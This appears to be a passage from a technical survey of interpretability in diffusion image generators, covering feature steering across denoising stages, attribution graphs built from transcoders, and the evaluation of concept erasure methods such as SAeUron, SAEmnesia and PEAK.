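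Xu and colleagues follow most of this procedure on diffusion transformers. They mark the target object with a segmentation model and add a feature's direction only inside that region. They scale the direction to size ρR(t), where R(t) is the typical size of an unmodified activation at that block and step and ρ is the chosen strength. Their benchmark has 1,000 cases, such as turning a table into a wooden one. They use SigLIP 2 to measure how much better the region matches the target phrase, and LPIPS to measure how much the rest of the image changes.

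They compare this with changing the prompt and with adding a "dense" direction, which is the whole difference between the activations of a run with the old prompt and a run with the new one. The table gives results for the one-step generator SANA-Sprint and its multi-step teacher SANA. The single-feature rows are averages over 15 dictionaries. Xu and colleagues chose the features for these rows by subtracting a reference phrase such as "table".

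| Intervention | Gain × 1,000, one-step | Outside change, one-step | Gain × 1,000, multi-step | Outside change, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 | 0.393 | 39.3 | 0.421 |
| Dense direction | 38.8 | 0.147 | 34.8 | 0.219 |
| Single feature | 30.6 | 0.160 | 28.4 | 0.239 |

A single feature achieved about four-fifths of the dense direction's gain but did slightly more damage outside the region. Measuring only the gain would have missed the extra damage. In one example, raising the strength for "red dress" from 0.15 to 0.30 didn't make the dress match better but nearly doubled the change elsewhere.

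The benchmark results don't include a random direction for comparison. This matters because Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for each case and kept the one with the largest gain. Even a meaningless direction would usually show some gain after that selection, so part of the 30.6 may come from the selection itself.

*DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit that handles much of the bookkeeping. The researcher writes a configuration file listing the prompts, the parts of the network to change, the strengths and the schedule of steps. The toolkit logs the model version, random seeds and full intervention for each run. It can zero, scale or corrupt activations, add directions, edit dictionary features, and carry activations from one model to another.

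Prakash and colleagues trained a small intervention that adds spectacles to pictures from SDXL Turbo, and applied it to one part of the U-Net at a time. For the prompt "A photo of Jack Sparrow", it worked best in the enlarging half, yet that version had the lowest CLIP score, 0.246 against 0.321 for the unedited picture. The score was misleading because it compared the picture with the original prompt, which doesn't mention spectacles. For Simba, the intervention worked best in the shrinking half, so the best part to change depended on the prompt.

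### Layout and style in Stable Diffusion 1.4

Tinaz and colleagues tested whether the effect of a feature depends on the stage of generation. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps and recorded activations from the middle block of the U-Net and one block on either side of it. They trained separate dictionaries for the first, middle and last steps, where the noise levels are about 13, 1.6 and 0.04. Each dictionary has 5,120 features. With 20 active at each position, the dictionaries for the prompted run explained between 45% and 65% of the variance, so the features don't capture a good part of each activation.

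To label the features, they used vision models to name and outline the objects in pictures from 40,000 further prompts. They gave a feature an object's name if the region where the feature was active matched the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

They then tried to predict where objects would end up. For 5,000 new prompts, they took the strongest features at each position, averaged the word embeddings of their labels, and marked the positions where this average was close to that of a noun in the prompt. At the first step, the middle block's predictions had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished pictures. The sampler had not made any updates by then, and the provisional clean picture showed nothing recognisable. Accuracy levelled off by the middle step. By the last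 step the features had become more specific, so the predicted region for "church" left out the doors and windows.

An IoU of 0.26 is a rough match. At that score, two regions of equal size would share about 41% of their area. Some of that overlap could come from typical composition, since boats are usually in the lower half of a picture and portrait subjects in the middle. Tinaz and colleagues also scored only nouns whose objects appeared in the picture, so the test measures how well the predictions locate an object, not whether they predict that it will appear. Comparing each prediction with pictures generated from the same prompt but different starting noise would show how much of the 0.26 is specific to the picture. Even clearly successful predictions wouldn't show whether the generator uses these features.

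Each intervention changed the middle block during one of three stages: early (noise levels above about 2.3, roughly 20 of the 50 steps), middle (2.3 to 0.57, roughly 20 steps) or final (below 0.57, roughly 10 steps).

To test layout, the researchers tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. They took all features labelled with that object, added their directions inside the quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. They then used a segmentation model to locate the object's centre. To test style, they added one feature at every position, using features for cartoons, paintings, and sea and sand, and ran the test with 1,000 prompts. They counted a style edit as successful if the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels rose by any amount.

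| Stage | Object in chosen quarter | Style success | Gain in CLIP similarity | Change in picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Chance is 25% for the layout test. (The paper's text attaches the 78% to the early stage, but its own table gives it for the final one.)

In the early stage, layout edits put objects where the researchers wanted them, while style edits rearranged the composition without adding the style. In the middle stage, style edits worked without changing the composition. Layout edits distorted the picture without moving anything, and sometimes changed existing objects. When the researchers tried to put a book in the top left, a tea cup in that corner turned into a book and the original large book stayed in place. In the final stage, both kinds of edit changed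 only fine texture.

The layout result is less clear than the table suggests, because the edits differed in strength as well as stage. Tinaz and colleagues used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final one. The middle-stage edit may have failed partly because it had a tenth of the early strength. The distortions suggest that a strength of 400 had some effect, but showing that objects could no longer be moved would require testing a range of strengths at each stage.

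The layout test may also be small. It covered ten objects and four quarters, and the three success rates correspond to 32, 14 and 9 out of 40, which suggests one picture for each combination. If so, the 80% is far beyond chance, but 14 or more successes would occur by luck about 10% of the time, so it's unclear whether a little control over layout remains in the middle stage.

For style, the strengths were nearly equal (8, 10 and 10), but the choice of features favoured the middle stage. The researchers picked the three features by looking at pictures for the middle step, then used the features with the most similar labels for the other steps. Cartoons give the fairest comparison, because the pictures that most activate the matched features look like cartoons at all three steps. The gain for cartoons was 0.010 in the early stage, 0.019 in the middle and 0.007 in the final one. The middle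 stage still did best, but by a factor of about two instead of three. Varying the strength of the cartoon feature didn't close the gap.

The success rates for style are weak evidence on their own. A meaningless change might raise the similarity about half the time, and edits in the final stage succeeded 78% of the time with almost no visible effect. It is more informative to consider the gain in similarity together with LPIPS, which measures how much the picture changed. Early edits changed the picture a great deal but raised the similarity only a little, while middle edits raised it more with less change to the picture.

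### What can go wrong, and how to check

Information can travel around the edited layer, so an edit may transform the layer's activations but hardly affect the provisional clean picture. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that the U-Net's skip connections are one reason their layout edits needed such large strengths. To test whether the problem is the feature or the layer, the researcher can replace the layer's entire activation, over the same steps, with one from a run where the object is in the desired place. If this moves the object but editing the feature doesn't, the problem is the feature. If neither moves it, the layer probably has little control over the outcome at those steps.

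Tinaz and colleagues expect diffusion transformers to solve the problem. Transformers may reduce it, but information can still bypass an edit because earlier blocks' outputs remain in the residual stream and later blocks can attend to unedited text and image tokens. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) addresses part of this in FLUX.1. It identifies the most influential block partly by transplanting activations between runs, and adds a direction at that block and every later one, rescaled to each block's activations.

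Another possible route is the unprompted run used for guidance, which Tinaz and colleagues also suspect. It is less likely, because guidance multiplies the effect of an edit made only to the prompted run. An edit to both runs isn't amplified this way, so it can look ineffective even when nothing is wrong with the feature, as with Surkov and colleagues' tiger texture. Researchers should report which run they changed and repeat the test without guidance. They can also use a model that needs only one run. According to *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), FLUX.1-dev needs one run per step because guidance was built in during training, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium still needs two. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) strengthens a text encoder feature for the prompted run and pushes the unprompted run away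 from it. That should make the edit more visible, but it also makes it hard to tell how much each change contributed to the result.

Later steps can also undo an edit or turn it into another object, because they receive only the noisy image, where the edit may have left a weak or implausible trace. Researchers can detect an undone edit by saving the provisional clean picture after each step, since the edit appears briefly and then fades. With a stochastic sampler, they can also save the noisy image just after the edit, restart from it many times, and compare the committor with that of the unedited run. If the provisional picture changes but the committor doesn't, later steps are undoing the edit. This matters even more for concept erasure, because a concept that seems to be gone may come back.

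Later steps may also spread an edit. Xu and colleagues found that edits made with the same dictionaries caused about 50% more change outside the target region in multi-step SANA than in its one-step student, while a new prompt caused only 7% more. The two models have different weights, so this comparison doesn't prove that the extra steps are the cause.

A realistic new picture after a strong edit isn't evidence that the edited feature means anything, because strong random edits can produce one too. Kwon and colleagues added random directions to the bottleneck. At the size of their smile direction, these had only small effects, but at three times that size they produced varied, realistic changes to the picture. The random control therefore has to match the edit in size. Tinaz and colleagues define their layout strength as a multiple of the usual size of the feature strengths at each position.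 Taken literally, and with directions of about unit length, 4,000 times that size is far outside anything the network normally computes. Their high success rate shows that the edit controls position, but not that the features do so at normal strengths.

A fixed strength also biases comparisons between steps. Shabalin and colleagues found that activations in FLUX.1 schnell grow about tenfold during generation, so an edit of constant size is about ten times larger relative to the activation at the beginning than at the end. The edit could appear to work early and fail late even if the network were equally sensitive throughout. Xu and colleagues remove this bias by scaling the strength by R(t).

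Random directions are also an imperfect control. In FLUX.1, a few dozen directions account for most of the variance, and a random direction mostly overlaps little with them. A researcher can add a second control using other features from the same dictionary, matched for how often and how strongly they are active.

Finally, an edit may fail because the researcher picked the wrong feature. A feature's label describes what activates it, but Xu and colleagues cite work on language models by Arad and colleagues (2025) showing that the features a concept activates can differ from those that produce the concept when changed. With the same SANA-Sprint dictionaries, selecting features by searching for the full target phrase gave an average gain of 21.8 over the whole benchmark, and subtracting a reference phrase from the search raised the gain to 30.6.

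A negative result therefore needs a positive control, an intervention that does change the property at that step. A dense direction from two runs is a good candidate. If it changes the property where the feature fails, the property is still open to change and the feature was a poor choice. If it also fails, the property is probably already fixed by that step. Tinaz and colleagues have only a partial control of this kind for layout in the middle stage. Their style edits show that the middle block can still affect the picture then, but not that any direction in it could still move an object.

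### Does the three-stage pattern hold elsewhere?

Tinaz and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly because they think the training objective shapes the features more than the architecture does. The early part of the pattern has reasonable support. In the same model, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg used probes instead of a dictionary and moved objects by adjusting activations in the early steps but not the late ones. Hertz and colleagues found that attention in the early steps determines composition in a different generator, Imagen.

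The claim about style is less secure. Kwon and colleagues gave faces a Pixar look with edits that began at the first step. But they extended the interval for that edit, so the later steps may have produced much of the look. They also report that their method rarely changes a picture's overall style.

Tinaz and colleagues divided the run into three intervals in advance, so the number of stages reflects their design. Their results can't show whether control over layout disappears suddenly or gradually, or when style becomes adjustable. Finding out would require moving a short editing window through the run. *Concept Insertion Success over Time in Diffusion Models through Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* does something similar with prompts, introducing a concept at a chosen timestep and estimating the probability that it remains in the finished image. The timing of successful insertion varied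 between models, and concepts of the same type could be easier to insert in different phases. A rule such as "style is set in the middle steps" probably obscures a wide range of noise levels, even within one model.

The boundaries don't carry over as step numbers either. Suppose a rectified-flow model with Stable Diffusion 3's shifted schedule had the same boundaries, at noise levels of 2.3 and 0.57. In a run of 50 steps evenly spaced in nominal time, the early stage would take about 28 steps, the middle 14 and the final 8, instead of 20, 20 and 10. The noise levels at the boundaries would probably differ too, because the models have different latent grids and resolutions.

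For transformers, there is little evidence from dictionary features. Xu and colleagues changed their features at every step, and Shabalin and colleagues changed theirs only in the first five of seven steps, mainly to avoid artefacts, so neither study shows how the effect of the same edit varies with the stage at which it is made.

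## Tracing how features influence one another

Changing a feature can show that it affects the image, but not how. Suppose one feature is active on the words "stop sign" and another on red areas of the image. A researcher can't tell from a list of active features whether the first raises the second, whether a third feature raises both, or whether something else suppresses the second. An account of the computation has to include these connections.

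Nonlinear sublayers make the connections between features hard to find. Each transformer block has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token separately through thousands of nonlinear units. A sparse autoencoder's feature usually involves many of these units. The feature's effect on features after the MLP therefore depends on what else is active, and researchers have to estimate it separately for each input.

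A transcoder gets around this by standing in for the MLP. Instead of reconstructing an activation, it takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(Ex + b), ŷ = Fz + c

As before, z holds the feature strengths, most of which are zero. Each feature responds to one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output. Along a path through MLPs alone, the strength of the connection between two features is the dot product of the earlier feature's output direction and the later feature's input direction. This strength is the same for every input. *DifFRACT* credits transcoders to work on language models by Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), and the graphs built from them to Ameisen and colleagues (2025).

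### Building an attribution graph

*DifFRACT* applies the method to FLUX.1 schnell, which makes a picture in four steps. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for the text tokens and one for the image tokens in each of the first 16 double-stream blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features. Like TIDE's dictionaries, each also adjusts its input for the noise level, though this adjustment makes almost no difference for the image tokens. The researchers compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders in three blocks. With the same number of active features, the transcoders fitted the MLP's output as well as the sparse autoencoders or slightly better.

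To build a graph, the researcher picks a target: one feature in one block, at one token position and one denoising step. The generator runs once on the prompt, and the researcher stores its activations and makes the network linear around them:

1. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, and add back the error that the transcoder makes on this input.
2. Fix the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other, at their stored values.
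3. Fix the scale factor in each normalisation layer (a layer that brings activations to a standard size) at its stored value.
4. Hold the set of active features constant.

On this one input, the simplified network still gives the original output, apart from rounding. But the target's input h, the number that its encoder computes before ReLU, is now a constant plus a sum of contributions. A source feature contributes

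A = z (g · f)

where z is its strength, f is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and g is the gradient of h at that point, which gives the change in h for a small change in each number of the residual stream. A single backward pass, the gradient calculation also used in training, gives g for every block and position. The remaining contributions come from the transcoders' errors and from the two inputs to the first block, which are the prompt's embedding and the noisy image.

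Suppose a "red" feature receives +9 from features active on "stop sign", −6 from features active on "white", +1 from the noisy image and +1 from errors. With the constant left out, these contributions sum to 5, so "red" is active. Without the "stop sign" features, the sum would be −4, and ReLU would set "red" to zero. Working with h instead of the final strength lets the researcher see which contributions keep an inactive feature off.

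Each source has sources of its own, and tracing all of them would take too many backward passes, so the researchers expand the graph greedily. They score every source found so far by its estimated influence on the target along all known paths, trace the top 50, update the scores, and repeat until they reach 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics card. They combine the sources they didn't trace into separate error nodes. Next they merge copies of the same feature at different positions, which reduces a typical graph for an image feature from about 10,000 nodes to 900. Finally, they prune each stream to the features that account for 80% of its influence.

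The median pruned graph for an image feature still has 310 nodes and about 16,000 connections, too many to read in full. The researchers inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each of about 150 graphs, grouped features that were active on the same words, and used the groups to form hypotheses.

The contributions add up by construction, so their sum is not evidence that the graph describes the original network. To test this, the researchers took 30 influential features from each of 86 graphs, removed them one at a time from the unmodified generator, and measured how much the other features changed. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.69 in graphs for image features and 0.56 in graphs for text features. The graphs identify the large influences reasonably well but rank the small ones less accurately. The 86 graphs came from the paper's own case studies, so they may not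 be typical.

### From the prompt to the image

To see how these connections change during generation, the researchers chose 20 pairs of a prompt and an image feature and built a graph for each pair at each of the four steps. For each graph, they calculated the share of the total absolute contributions that came from the text tokens. They repeated this on FLUX.1 dev, which takes 50 steps, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 40, at steps with matching noise levels.

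| Noise level | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 3 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 1 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 0.33 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

In the FLUX models, most of the shift from text to image happens between the first two rows. Some of this is unavoidable, since the noisy image contains no information about the picture at the first step. The share of connections that cross between text and image tokens also falls, from 14.9% to 2.0% in FLUX.1 schnell. FLUX.1 dev's lower starting share comes from six targets whose features are barely active in pure noise.

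The shift is only partial in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. About half of the attribution at its first step comes directly from the prompt's embedding, without passing through any text feature, and 17% still does at the lowest noise level, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models. Targets also vary widely, with image tokens supplying over 90% of the attribution for six of the 20 by the end. The model uses classifier-free guidance, but its graphs cover only the prompted run. They are also the least faithful of the three sets, with a median rank correlation of 0.57 in the removal test. The size of the shift is therefore less certain than its direction.

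The text share of 5.4% measures how much the network still draws on the text tokens at the fourth step. The prompt can account for more than 5.4% of the picture, because the noisy image already contains whatever the prompt contributed at the first three steps, and the graph counts all of that as image.

An intervention supports this reading. The researchers multiplied the strengths of the text features for "cat" by −30, which pushes the activations hard in the opposite direction instead of just switching the features off. Across 12 prompts with three starting noises each, doing this in the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of the 36 pictures (72.2%), while doing it in the last two steps removed it from none. A watercolour style behaved the same way in a single example. This is compatible with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that they could still add a style in the middle stage, because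 the first two steps of a four-step run already bring the noise level down to 1.

### Why a white stop sign comes out red

When the prompt asks for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 schnell often draws a red one. In the graph for an image feature that is active on red areas, features active on the words "stop sign" contribute positively and features for "white" contribute negatively, but the positive contributions are larger. This suggests correcting the error by suppressing both the red associations of "stop sign" and the red feature itself.

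The researchers tried this on prompts for a white stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate, with 30 starting noises each. Suppressing only the red feature fixed fewer than half of the pictures. Also suppressing three text features from that feature's graph fixed 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt.

Four features might work better than one just because they change more of the network. The researchers therefore compared several ways of choosing the three companions, this time on eight prompts with 30 starting noises each. The alternatives used only feature strengths, so they would also work with a sparse autoencoder. One person labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

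| Companions of the red feature | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| None, red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
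| Chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's features produced the requested colour more often than those chosen by co-activation, 82.1% against 76.7%, but the difference is not statistically significant. Their clearer advantage was destroying fewer objects, by 7.9 percentage points. That gap fell to 2.5 points when a vision-language model relabelled the pictures, which is not significant either. A single prompt, for a blue strawberry, accounts for 30 of the roughly 33 objects that the graph's features destroyed. The comparison also favoured the graph's features because they had already worked on three of the eight prompts.

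The results on the other generators are stronger. The researchers chose new features for each model using rules fixed in advance, and the vision-language model did the labelling. Among pictures that were originally red, the graph's features produced the requested colour 81.9% of the time on FLUX.1 dev, compared with 62.7% for co-activation. They destroyed 7.2% of the objects, compared with 31.3%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they produced the requested colour 65.7% of the time, compared with 41.4%, but destroyed a third of the objects.

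### Connections that a ranking by activity misses

Graphs also contain negative connections. The graph for a cat feature included a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and lowers cat features. Reversing this text feature on dog prompts never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features produced one in 1 of 36 pictures. Doing both at once, at lower strengths, turned the dog into a cat in 13 of 36. Because the strengths also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the text feature's effect. However, a researcher who looked only for features active on "cat" would not have found the text feature.

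In another example, the graph for the prompt "a baseball bat on a table" includes features for the bat's context, which are active on words such as "batter" and "glove" that don't appear in the prompt. Three annotators judged that suppressing these features left a plain stick in 87.5% of pictures, while suppressing the features for the bat itself more often replaced or removed the object. The vision-language model counted only 37.5%, because it still classified many of the sticks as bats. This disagreement suggests that the size of the effect depends on how people define a bat.

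The text tokens can also represent something correctly without much effect on the picture. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", the researchers found text features for emptiness that were active on "without". Amplifying these features left the cat out of 12.5% of pictures, compared with 8.75% when nothing was changed. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed it every time. The word "cat" seems to add a cat even when the prompt says there isn't one.

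### A case where the algorithm is known

Researchers can't check whether a graph of how FLUX draws a cat is correct, because nobody knows the correct account. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which earlier work on transformers had already identified an algorithm. The letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22. A small diffusion transformer receives pictures of two letters and must draw the letter for their sum, starting again from zero after 22. For example, given U (20) and F (5), it should draw C (2), because 25 − 23 = 2.

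The known algorithm places the numbers around a circle and adds angles. With w = 2πk/23 for some whole number k,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar identity holds for the sine. A network that uses this method should first represent each number by sines and cosines, and then multiply them in these pairs.

Kim and colleagues looked for both stages in a one-layer model with a single fixed picture per letter. They analysed a single step, the model's prediction from pure noise. The attention sublayer contained sines and cosines of the separate numbers at four values of k. Inside the MLP, just before its nonlinearity, products of these sines and cosines had largely replaced the individual terms. The researchers then estimated the directions that represent the correct answer and measured the activations along them. The pairs of products in the identities accounted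 for 87% to 96% of the variation in these activations, with the expected signs.

They then trained a model on 256 different pictures of each letter and sampled it in 50 steps. This model needed an extra MLP before the attention sublayer, apparently to sort the varied pictures into letters first. It drew the right letter for 94% of the pairs that were not in its training data. To find out when the model calculates the right letter, the researchers added noise to a picture of a wrong letter to match a chosen step, then had the model finish from there. In early steps the model could replace the wrong letter with the right one, but from step 20 onwards it never did. If the steps are evenly spaced in time, step 20 is at a noise level of 1.5.

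The circular structure in the activations faded over the same period. Across models with different numbers of letters and two character sets, the step where this decline accelerated the most predicted the step where correction failed (R² = 0.84). Kim and colleagues conclude that the model calculates first, then refines the drawing.

The network learned this division, although the task doesn't require it. In the training data, each pair of letters always comes with the correct answer, so a perfect denoiser would draw the correct letter at any noise level, even from a noisy picture of the wrong one. The trained model presumably stops using the two input letters at lower noise because, during training, the noisy picture alone was always enough to identify the answer at those noise levels. This could also explain FLUX's declining use of the text tokens.

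### When the text tokens get their content from the image

Sources are harder to divide into text and image in newer generators. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 encode the prompt with a chat language model, whose template adds tokens around the prompt, such as markers for the end of the user's turn. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 have no such tokens. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that image tokens in Qwen-Image attend heavily to the template tokens. On short prompts, five template tokens received 76% of the image tokens' attention to text. In FLUX.2, the template's share was 92%.

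The template tokens contain almost nothing about the prompt when they enter the denoiser. When Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, the pictures usually kept the same object. But the tokens acquire content inside the network. To find its source, the researchers stopped the template tokens from attending to either the prompt's words or the image tokens, one block after another. The apple in their example survived when the template tokens couldn't attend to the words "An apple", but disappeared within two blocks when they couldn't attend to the image tokens. Cutting off attention in the first block alone had little effect.

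The researchers infer that the prompt's meaning enters the image tokens in the first block and is copied from there to the template tokens in the second, and that later blocks retrieve it from the template tokens. They ran this test at a single denoising step of a distilled model, so the route might differ at lower noise. Swapping in the template activations from a run with the prompt "A banana" badly disrupted the apple but produced no banana, so part of the object's identity must remain in the image tokens and the prompt's own words.

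Full runs suggest that later steps depend little on direct attention to the prompt's words. A transformer computes attention in parallel units called heads, and Qwen-Image has 1,440. Li and colleagues removed the 288 heads that attended most to the prompt's words for the last 80% of the steps. The GenEval score fell only from 76.1 to 75.5, whereas removing 288 random heads lowered it to 51.3.

In a graph like *DifFRACT*'s for Qwen-Image, connections from template tokens would count as text, even though much of what those tokens carry would have come from image tokens one block earlier. The text share would then overstate how much the network uses the prompt. It would help to count template tokens separately from prompt tokens, and to trace each path back to the inputs instead of classifying it by its last source. A graph with fixed attention weights would also not explain why the image tokens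 attend to the template.

### What it would take to trace influence across steps

Each graph in *DifFRACT* partly explains one feature at one step. In the pruned graphs for image features, other features account for 46% of the quantity to be explained (h without its constant), error nodes for 30%, and the prompt's embedding and the noisy image for 12%. Thresholds and pruning remove the rest. For text features, other features account for 84%. The graphs are therefore less complete for image features, which matter most at the later steps.

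Each graph includes the noisy image as a single input. Earlier steps affect the target only through this image, so the graph for step four can't show which features at step one influenced the target.

The sampler itself would be easy to include, because its update is linear. FLUX.1 schnell's four steps each reduce t by about 0.25. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the network's outputs at the first three steps, the noisy image at the fourth is

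x = ε − 0.25 (V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

where ε is the starting noise. Now let G be the gradient of a target at step four with respect to this noisy image. The image's contribution to the target is

G · x = G · ε − 0.25 (G · V₁ + G · V₂ + G · V₃)

Each product G · V is a single number that depends on the output of one earlier step. A researcher could use it as the target of a new graph at that step, then repeat the process back to the starting noise. With classifier-free guidance, each V combines a prompted and an unprompted run, so both runs would need graphs.

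Tracing through the rest of the network is harder. *DifFRACT*'s transcoders stop at the sixteenth block, leaving three double-stream and 38 single-stream blocks before the output. Covering the single-stream blocks would take at least 38 more transcoders, which required more computing power than the researchers had. Unexplained contributions would also accumulate. As a rough guide, if features explained 46% of the contributions at every step, a chain across two steps would retain about 21%, and a chain across four less than 5%. The fixed attention weights are also correct only for the original run. A change at step one alters the noisy image, which can alter the attention weights at every later step, so a linear calculation could miss much of the effect.

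Researchers could test a particular path by intervening on it, without a complete graph. Suppose they think that text features for "cat" at step one activate an image feature for cat ears at step three. They could suppress the text features at step one only, let a deterministic sampler continue, and check whether the ear feature weakens. They could then repeat the run, but restore the original noisy image around the cat's head before step two, to see whether the influence passed through that region. This technique, called activation patching, measures the full nonlinear effect, but researchers can test only the paths they think to try.

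Text diffusion models are an easier case because the information passed between their steps is closer to language. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma repeatedly revises a block of tokens, passing the current tokens and one vector per position to the next step. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) restricted each vector to the few tokens to which the model assigned a probability of at least 3%, and performance on their benchmarks didn't fall. Even at the first steps, over 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same or a nearby position.

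Still, reading these tokens doesn't explain how one step affects the next. In one example, Engels and colleagues asked for a number sequence in which the word "Gold" replaces a final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it, so the finished text didn't show that the calculation had depended on the 3. Engels and colleagues list activation patching across denoising steps as an open problem. The task is even harder for an image generator, because a noisy latent grid has no vocabulary for reading such intermediate results.

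## Checking whether a removed concept is gone

When developers say that a generator can no longer draw nudity, a particular artist's style or a named character, they usually mean that they have applied concept erasure, which alters the generator or its activations to stop it producing a chosen concept. If an auditor tries 300 prompts and sees no nudity, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, even if those prompts are a fair sample of what users type, because a 1% rate would produce zero cases in 300 about 5% of the time. The test also doesn't measure how often nudity would appear for users who type other kinds of prompts.

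Suppression means that the concept stays out of the generated images under the conditions tested. Removal is the stronger claim that the generator can no longer represent the concept and behaves as though its training images had never included it. A suppressed concept may still be in the weights, and people can sometimes recover it. The boundary of a removed concept is also unclear. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also erase Edvard Munch, and concede that current methods can't control this.

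### Suppressing features during generation

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) use a sparse autoencoder to block concepts during image generation without changing the generator's weights. They work on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, an erasure benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. To choose where to intervene, they disabled the U-Net's cross-attention blocks one at a time. Disabling up.1.1 damaged objects the most, and disabling up.1.2 almost completely removed the style.

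They trained one dictionary on each of these two blocks, pooling activations from all 50 denoising steps. Each dictionary has 20,480 features, with 32 active per position on average, and leaves a little under a fifth of the variance unexplained. To find the features for a concept, they compare prompts that contain it with prompts that don't. If m(i, t) is the average strength of feature i at step t, its score is

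score = m(i, t) / Σⱼ m(j, t) on prompts with the concept, minus the same ratio on prompts without it.

A feature that supplies 4% of the total strength on pictures of cats and 1% on other pictures scores 0.03. Dividing by the total prevents features that are active on everything from dominating the list. Each step has its own scores, so the selected features can change during the run even though the dictionary doesn't. Cywiński and Deja select one feature per step for styles and an average of 1.9 for objects.

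During generation, the method checks each selected feature at every position and step. If the feature's strength z is above its usual average, the method replaces z with

γ m z

where m is now the feature's average strength on the concept and γ is a negative number. This pushes the activation away from the concept instead of just deleting the feature. For styles γ is −1, while for objects it ranges from −1 to −30, tuned separately for each object. The method then converts the features back into an activation and restores whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct.

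UnlearnCanvas scores the results with image classifiers. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images generated from prompts for the erased concept that the classifier labels as something else. Two other scores measure how often the generator still draws the concepts it should keep. If the erased concept is an object, for example, one score covers other objects and the other covers styles. When erasing styles, SAeUron averaged 97.85% across the three scores, the best of ten methods. When erasing objects, it averaged 83.69%, second to SalUn, a fine-tuning method that averaged 94.28%.

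The dictionary has to be trained on the concept. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half of the styles, unlearning accuracy was 99.8% for those styles and 51% for the rest.

### What labels and matched prompts add

A dictionary trained without labels may spread "cat" over several features, some of which also respond to dogs. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained dictionary, assigns each concept to its highest-scoring feature, and continues training with labels taken from the prompts. One added loss term encourages the assigned feature to be active whenever its concept is in the prompt, and another discourages object and style features from rising and falling together.

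This concentrated the concepts. The top score for flowers rose from 0.017 to 0.040, and suppressing an object took an average multiplier of −6.6 instead of −21. The average benchmark score for objects was 91.5%, compared with 82.3% when Cassano and colleagues ran SAeUron's released code. After they suppressed nine objects at once, unlearning accuracy was 92%, compared with 64% for SAeUron, but accuracy on everything else had fallen to 61% and 48% respectively.

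Supervision didn't fix the confusion between similar concepts. In both SAeUron and the main version of SAEmnesia, the same feature was most active for cats and dogs at ten timesteps. The extra training also covers only labelled concepts. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) instead lets each concept keep many features but trains the overall patterns to differ between concepts.

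Both SAeUron and SAEmnesia run alongside the generator, and detaching the dictionary restores the original model exactly. They are therefore suppression by design, and for a model whose weights are public they are weak suppression. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, use a dictionary to decide what to suppress and then train the change into the weights. They write matched prompts with and without the concept and give each feature an importance in each set:

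importance = average strength over all steps × share of steps at which the feature is among the strongest.

A feature qualifies if its importance is high when the concept is present but not when it is absent. They then fine-tune a copy of the generator to push the qualifying features towards zero while keeping all the others as they were in the original. The copy trains on partly denoised images from the original generator's runs, so it learns from states it will encounter in use.

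Multiplying by the share of steps favours features that are active throughout. For example, a feature with strength 5 at 10 of 50 steps and a feature with strength 1 at all 50 both have an average strength of 1. But if each counts among the strongest whenever it is active, the first has an importance of 0.2 and the second has an importance of 1. A feature that is active only briefly could therefore be missed. Cywiński and Deja's step-by-step scores don't have this problem.

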